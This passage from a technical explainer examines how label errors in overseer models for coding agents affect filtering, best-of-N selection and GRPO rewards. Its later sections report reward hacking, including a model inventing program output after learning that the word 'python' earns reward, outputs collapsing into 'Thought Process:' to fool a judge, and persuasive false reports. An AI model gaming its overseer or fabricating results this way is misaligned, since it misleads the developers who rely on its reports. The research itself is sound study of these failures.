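The method treats the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it gives the best labeller the lowest estimate. When labeller 1 accepts a run and the other two reject it, the estimates imply a 90% chance that the run is wrong, but 58% of such runs are correct. An overseer trained on the resulting labels would learn the shared mistake with high confidence.

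This problem can't be detected from the three averages alone, because three unknown accuracies can fit them exactly. A fourth labeller would provide a check. If errors are independent, multiplying the average for labellers 1 and 2 by the average for 3 and 4 must give the same result as multiplying the average for 1 and 4 by the average for 2 and 3. If labeller 4 is 70% accurate and independent of the others, both results are 0.096 without shared errors. With shared errors, the second rises to 0.16. The mismatch shows that something is wrong, but errors shared by 1 and 4 could equally cause it. Checking a few runs on which the labellers disagree would help identify the cause.

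### Bad labels and hard runs

*Confident learning*, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, is a way to look for false labels when each run has only one label. It compares each run's label with a score from a model that wasn't trained on that run. To get these scores, a developer splits the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others.

The method sets a separate threshold for each kind of label. A run labeled "wrong" counts as probably correct if its score is at least the average score of the runs labeled "correct". A run labeled "correct" counts as probably wrong if its score is no higher than the average for the runs labeled "wrong". The method then scales these counts to the number of labels of each kind to estimate how many are false. Using averages instead of a fixed cutoff of 0.5 accounts for a model that tends to score everything too low or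 too high.

The method works very well when label errors are random and the overseer is ideal. In the running example, correct runs score 0.80 and wrong runs score 0.10. The average score is 0.72 for runs labeled "correct" and 0.23 for runs labeled "wrong", so the method flags all 150 false labels and no others.

The method fails when the overseer has learned the label errors. In the variant where all 100 false negatives are fixes without the unstated wording, the overseer scores those fixes at 0, matching their labels, so the method flags none of them. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the same pattern occurs in every part.

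The method can also flag correct labels. Suppose 100 runs use an unusual approach that works one time in ten, and all are labelled correctly. A well-calibrated overseer scores them all at 0.1, so the ten successes look like labelling mistakes. Deleting them would teach the next overseer that the approach never works. When an overseer disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong, or the outcome may just have been hard to predict.

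More labels on the same run can help distinguish false labels from hard cases. If four independent labellers all contradict the original label, it is probably false, whereas an even split suggests a hard case. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the Dawid–Skene model to estimate each item's difficulty as well as each labeller's accuracy.

It is therefore better to review flagged runs than to delete them automatically. In Wan and colleagues' work, a coding agent flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and reviewers left 32 of them unchanged. Reviewing flagged runs can't replace a random audit, because the share of false labels among them is a poor estimate of the share in the rest of the data.

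### The overseer's AUC on noisy test labels

False test labels also lower the finished overseer's measured AUC. In the running example, the false share is f₁ = 0.111 among "correct" labels and f₀ = 0.182 among "wrong" labels. Take a random run with each label. If the overseer's true AUC is 0.90, the pair falls into one of these cases:

| Run labeled "correct" | Run labeled "wrong" | Share of pairs | Chance that the run labeled "correct" scores higher |
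|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | Truly wrong | 0.727 | 0.90 |
| Truly correct | Truly correct | 0.162 | 0.50 |
| Truly wrong | Truly wrong | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| Truly wrong | Truly correct | 0.020 | 0.10 |

Multiplying across and adding up gives 0.655 + 0.081 + 0.045 + 0.002 = 0.78. This matches the formula for AUC on noisy labels from Menon and colleagues. Solved for the true AUC, it becomes

true AUC = (noisy AUC − (f₁ + f₀)/2) / (1 − f₁ − f₀),

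which turns 0.78 back into 0.90. The correction rests on random label errors. A false success has to get the same range of scores as any other wrong run, and a false failure the same range as any other correct run. The figures for f₁ and f₀ must also come from the test set itself or from runs like it.

An audit of 100 labels of each kind might only narrow f₁ to between 6% and 19% and f₀ to between 12% and 27%. If both are at the low end, the corrected AUC is 0.84, and if both are at the high end, it exceeds 1. The two rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but a corrected AUC still needs an interval.

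The correction can make a bad overseer look perfect if the label errors are systematic. The overseer that learned the unstated wording has a true AUC of 0.80 but scores 0.95 on the noisy labels, which the formula corrects to an impossible 1.14. A corrected value well above 1 therefore suggests that the overseer has learned some of the label errors. A less accurate overseer could learn the same errors and still get a plausible corrected value.

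Measuring AUC on audited runs avoids the assumption about label errors, but the result depends on which runs are audited. A developer who mostly checks runs that the overseer scored high will see few correct runs that it scored low, even though these have a large effect on AUC. Cronin and Vickers simulated this problem with 5,000 patients and a test whose true AUC was 0.75. Only 10% of patients had a biopsy, mostly those with high test results. Even after the standard correction, five repetitions gave AUCs from 0.55 to 0.85. They estimated that the result was about as precise as one from 100 fully checked patients.

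### Dividing a budget between relabelling and new runs

For random errors, a short calculation shows what a check is worth. Take n runs that look alike to the overseer, half of them correct. With true labels, the estimated share of correct runs has a variance of 0.25/n. With the running error rates, 45% of the labels are positive, and the corrected estimate has a variance of

(0.45 × 0.55)/(0.70² × n) = 0.505/n.

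One true label is therefore about as informative as two noisy ones. Since a relabelled run already had a noisy label, checking it adds about as much information as one new run with a noisy label. With these rates, relabelling is the better choice if a check costs less than producing and labelling a new run. If a and b were both 0.4, one true label would be worth 25 noisy ones, and relabelling would make sense even if a check cost much more.

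Runs of the same task can share label errors. If one unfair test mislabels all the correct runs of a task, repairing the test and rerunning it corrects all of those labels at once. For labels from tests, checking tasks therefore often takes less work than checking runs, and money for new runs is better spent mainly on new tasks.

New runs with the same kind of label don't help against systematic errors, but a few checks can. Relabeling 20 of the 100 fixes that lack the unstated wording raises their ideal score from 0 to 0.20, above the wrong runs' 0.10, and restores the correct ranking. This takes 20 checks if the developer has noticed the pattern, or about 110 if the checks go to random runs labeled "wrong".

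Experiments on training with few trusted labels also support targeted checks. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models trained on their own majority answers. Such models can collapse as training reinforces a shared mistake. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. When several judges supply the labels, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) recommends using a small set of trusted labels to calibrate all the judges instead of selecting a few of them.

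A developer can reasonably start by checking a random sample of both kinds of label, large enough to estimate a and b and to reveal any common cause of error. If the errors look scattered, the rest of the budget can go to more checks or new runs, whichever is cheaper. If they have a common cause, the budget should go to fixing it and relabelling the affected runs. The developer should keep some of the randomly checked runs out of training and test the overseer on them. With 100 correct and 100 wrong runs, this test can measure a true AUC of 0.90 to within about 0.04.

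## What label errors do once the overseer is used

An overseer that has learned some of the errors in its training labels repeats them in its scores. Developers use these scores to filter runs, choose among candidates and reward an agent, and an error that does little harm in one use can do serious harm in another.

### Filtering when successes are rare

Suppose an overseer accepts 80% of correct runs and 10% of wrong ones, and a developer keeps whatever it accepts as training data. With 1,000 runs, the result depends heavily on how hard the tasks are:

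| | One run in five succeeds | One run in fifty succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs accepted | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong runs accepted | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of accepted runs that are correct | 67% | 14% |

On the harder tasks there are 49 wrong runs for every correct one, so when the overseer accepts 10% of the wrong runs, only 14% of all the runs it accepts are correct. Accepting every correct run would raise that share only to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%.

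Developers often sample a hard task repeatedly until some run passes, which makes this worse. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of passing answers that are false as (1 − p)a divided by the share of all answers that pass, where p is the true success rate and a is the false-positive rate. If almost every answer is wrong and one in N passes, this is roughly N × a. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a pass that took ten attempts has about a 10% chance of being false, and one that took fifty, about 50%. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed and found the same trend, while model judges underestimated the number of false ones. Successes on the hardest tasks are therefore the least reliable, and developers may train the next agent or overseer on them.

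### Why best-of-N selection finds the overseer's mistakes

The table gives the chance of ending up with a correct run when the same overseer chooses at random among the candidates it accepts. If it accepts none, the task counts as unsolved.

| Candidates | One in five succeeds: overseer | Perfect overseer | One in fifty succeeds: overseer | Perfect overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
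| 8 | 59% | 83% | 9% | 15% |
| 32 | 67% | 99.9% | 14% | 48% |

The overseer's results stop rising at 67% and 14%, the shares from the filtering example. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that the loss from false positives is at most N × a, where N is the number of candidates, so false positives hardly matter when N is small and a is tiny. With eight candidates and a = 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.8 percentage points.

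*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows that selection gets worse quickly as a checker makes more errors. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 school mathematics problems, and a checker chose among them with some of its verdicts deliberately flipped. Accuracy was 77.2% with a perfect checker, 53.1% with 10% of the verdicts flipped, and 28.7% with 30% flipped. At 50%, selection was no better than picking an answer at random, and a checker that looked only at the format of the answer did equally badly.

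Most overseers give graded scores, and developers take the run with the highest one. A larger N then can make the result worse. Suppose 20% of runs are correct, and 1% are wrong but end in a false report so persuasive that the overseer scores them above every correct run. It ranks the remaining 79% below all correct runs. Selection succeeds only if the candidates include a correct run and no persuasive false one, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.79ᴺ:

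| Candidates | 1 | 8 | 14 | 32 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing a correct run | 20% | 77% | 83% | 72% | 37% | 5% |

This overseer has an AUC of 0.99. AUC compares typical pairs of runs, but the highest score among 300 candidates comes from the top of the scale, where all the persuasive false reports are. Gupta and Joshi cite a proof that the accuracy achievable with many samples depends on how the verifier behaves near a false-positive rate of zero, and that tests with few samples can't predict this accuracy. The overseers that Shum and colleagues trained on little data showed a similar decline as the number of candidates grew.

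Running the overseer several times on each candidate may not help, because the verdicts on one candidate are not independent. If the overseer accepts a false report 60% of the time, a majority vote over nine runs accepts it 73% of the time.

### Rewarding an agent when errors are random

If errors are random, correct runs in a GRPO group earn 1 − b on average and wrong runs earn a. The group average is a + Jp, by the identity derived earlier. Subtracting it gives

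correct runs: (1 − b) − (a + Jp) = J(1 − p),

wrong runs: a − (a + Jp) = −Jp.

With perfect labels, the average advantage would be 1 − p for correct runs and −p for wrong ones. The false-positive rate raises every reward equally, so subtracting the average reward removes it and leaves the true advantage multiplied by J. In the running example, where J is 0.70, if a quarter of the runs are correct, correct runs get an average advantage of 0.525 instead of 0.75, and wrong runs get −0.175 instead of −0.25.

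GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad and colleagues show that this makes the gap between correct and wrong runs J/σ, where σ is that standard deviation. In their analysis, training removes wrong solutions whenever J is positive, only more slowly when J is small. They tested this on Python problems with a small Qwen model that solved about 12.8% of new problems before training:

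| a | b | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

J ranks the results well, but false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The division by σ may explain this. When successes are rare, a high false-negative rate leaves nearly all rewards at zero, so σ is small and dividing by it makes the signal larger. At the model's starting success rate, J/σ is 1.56 in the third row and 0.68 in the fourth.

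The experiment stopped after two passes through the data, so it can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. In many training setups they would not, because developers often add a *KL penalty*, which reduces the model's reward as it moves away from its starting version. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. The errors weaken the reward, so the penalty balances it sooner, and longer training does not recover the lost accuracy.

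### False positives the agent can learn to trigger

The calculation above treats a as a constant. Suppose an overseer accepts any run whose report contains a certain phrase, and 5% of wrong runs contain it at first. With no other errors, a is 0.05 and J is 0.95. But the phrase earns a reward, so training makes it more common. Once every run contains it, a is 1 and J is 0, although the overseer hasn't changed.

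Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding errors to a perfect arithmetic checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, and training with the perfect checker raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed learning, but accepting any answer that contained a chosen word lowered final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

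With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and mostly kept calculating correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an output block with an invented number, though no program had run. In one case the supposed output was −33.05 when the right answer was 79.637. Coding agents can invent test results in the same way, so this failure is worth taking seriously even in a toy task.

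Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to two quantities they measured before training, the pattern's frequency and its *conditional advantage* (the average true advantage of the answers that contain it). A common pattern found mostly in wrong answers led to collapse, while one found mostly in correct answers led to a plateau. Rare patterns associated with wrong answers tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

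The overall error rate poorly predicted how training would end. In one version, the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, and accuracy levelled off. When it accepted near misses in only one direction, it made fewer false positives at the start, but training ended worse because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives did much less harm, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but a model can learn this way only if it produces some correct answer that the checker accepts, and in the moto task the agent never did.

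Many false positives that occur in practice are hard for a model to exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which weak tests for short programs inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model did not produce more false passes over 800 steps and its accuracy on new problems hardly changed. This fits the SWE-Gym experiment, where adding tests to catch false positives had no detectable effect. Model judges have weaknesses that are easier to exploit. In another study Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer.

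Occasional true rewards help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on every tenth step, accuracy no longer levelled off early, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct work.

### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Two papers from 2026 have titles that appear to contradict each other. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts, making a new random draw each time a problem came up. With no reversals, the average reward on 90 held-out problems was 0.890. The reward stayed within 1 point of that when they reversed up to 20% of groups and within about 2 points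 at 30%, but fell sharply when they reversed 40% or more. The sample was small, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang used a model's own mistakes as reference answers and found losses of 8 to 10 points. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, so they found no safe level. The model received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the true ones, because it already tended to give them. Zhu and Kang also corrected earlier work by other researchers, in which training on wrong labels had looked harmless because a dataset described as entirely wrong contained many right answers.

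Gupta and Joshi argue that the papers disagree because they study different kinds of error. Working out J for a single problem supports this. When Plesner and colleagues reverse 20% of groups, J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6 on every problem, and later visits to a problem outweigh the occasional reversal. When Zhu and Kang put a wrong answer in the key, the checker rejects every correct solution to that problem (b = 1) and accepts wrong solutions that match the key (a > 0). J is then −a, so every visit to the problem trains the model in the wrong direction.

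The contrast also appears within the first paper, where Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model judge that predicts whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the held-out reward peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 peak with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores kept rising. Each result comes from a single training run, but the smaller judge was clearly not good enough to replace the tests.

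Random errors lowered the final reward more when they reversed the results of individual runs than when they reversed whole groups. Reversing a whole group either preserves the comparison between its runs or inverts it, whereas reversing individual runs scrambles the comparison. At an error rate of 10%, the final reward was 0.863 with individual runs reversed, 0.883 with whole groups reversed and 0.884 with no errors.

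However, the kind of error can't be the whole explanation. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also replaced true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong ones. (This Rahman is not the lead author of the TRAVERSE study.) Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted. Llama models deteriorated at 50% corruption and above, and so did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rare in their pretraining data. A Llama model first trained on more mathematical text and worked reasoning also improved despite 70% corruption.

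These results conflict with Zhu and Kang's less than they seem to, because a model can improve on its starting point and still end well below one trained on clean labels. Some of the answers labeled wrong may also have been right, as in the dataset that Zhu and Kang corrected. But the difference between models remains, and it also appears when the errors are purely random. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.4, El Mansouri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9% on a mathematics benchmark, while Llama-3.2-3B fell only from 52.8% to 52.6%. The survey's explanation covers why one paper found steady harm and the other found little, but it doesn't predict how much a given error will harm a given model.

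### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a and b are known, a developer can correct rewards the same way as scores, by replacing each reward r with (r − a)/J. In the running example, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14.

This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation cancel both parts of it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, or skip the division. They estimated a and b for existing reward models on a fifth of the training data. On school mathematics, the correction raised a small Llama model's score from 52.5% to 59.2% with one reward model, and a small Qwen model's from 70.9% to 73.2%. On code, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

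Without the division, the corrected advantage is the uncorrected one divided by J. The correction strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but never changes which runs in a group training favours. This explains why it can recover accuracy lost to a weakened signal, though often only partly. In the experiment where Qwen3-4B fell to 24.9%, correction raised it only to 31.6%. Gupta and Joshi add that restoring a standard limit on the size of each update raised one uncorrected result by about 6 points, so part of the correction's benefit may come from compensating for an unusual setup that lacked this limit.

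The same calculation shows that this correction must fail on problems with a wrong answer in the key, because making the reward stronger pushes the model harder towards that wrong answer. This is probably why the correction that Zhu and Kang tried made no difference in mathematics, even with the true error rates. On their database-query tasks, models trained with the correction were still 5 to 16 points less accurate than models trained on repaired labels.

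Corrections that collect new information have an advantage here. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that sends about 10% of rejected answers to a second model and uses its verdicts to estimate the false-negative rate during training. When the false negatives depended on the answer's format, accuracy was 31.2% with this correction and 20.4% without it. Neither this method nor El Mansouri and colleagues' has been tested against false positives that the model can learn to trigger.

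### Why error rates shift as the agent changes

Judges' error rates differ between agents and can change while a single agent trains. Suppose an overseer accepts 2% of clumsy failures and 80% of persuasive ones, and nine in ten failures are clumsy. Its false-positive rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80% = 9.8%. Training an agent against this overseer quickly removes the clumsy failures, because the overseer rarely rewards them, but leaves the persuasive ones. Once the two kinds are equally common, the false-positive rate has risen to 41%.

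The agent may also produce runs unlike any in the overseer's training data, such as a new way of working around a missing tool, so the overseer has had no chance to learn which of these succeed. The false-negative rate can fall if the agent learns to avoid whatever the overseer wrongly rejects, or rise if the agent starts to find correct solutions that the overseer doesn't recognise.

Gupta and Joshi report cases of this drift during training. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. Another run rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer. The accuracy of that reward fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. An audit before training would have missed both problems, so developers need to repeat the audit as the agent changes.

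### From short answers to long agent runs

Most of this evidence comes from short mathematics or programming tasks with a fixed checker. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen's results need particular care because one Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. It could also complete more than half of the benchmark's problems from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before. The survey includes no training studies of verifiers for agents, although the SWE-Gym and SWE-RM experiments provide some evidence.

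The effect of rare successes on filtering follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any overseer with the stated error rates. The selection effect should also carry over, and long runs may worsen it because they leave more room for a persuasive but false account. Specific thresholds, such as tolerance of 20% reversed groups, probably don't carry over.

An overseer usually gives a score between 0 and 1, so the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong runs on the same task replaces J. An overseer that has learned "runs on this issue fail" lowers every score in the group by a similar amount. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the error, so an error tied to the task can be harmless there, as it is in best-of-N selection. But an overseer that has learned to reject fixes without a certain error message lowers only some of the scores, so the agent learns to write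 that message.

The finding about exploitable false positives is the most likely to matter for trained overseers. An overseer's graded score, unlike a fixed test's pass or fail, rewards an agent for each small step towards whatever the overseer overrates. Agents are likely to exploit model judges' overrating of confident closing reports, because they already write such reports often and training can easily reinforce the habit. It is uncertain how soon an agent would do this. SWE-RM's less accurate overseer made training collapse, but the two overseers differed in several ways, and no one has yet added known label errors to an overseer's training data and then trained an agent on that overseer's scores.
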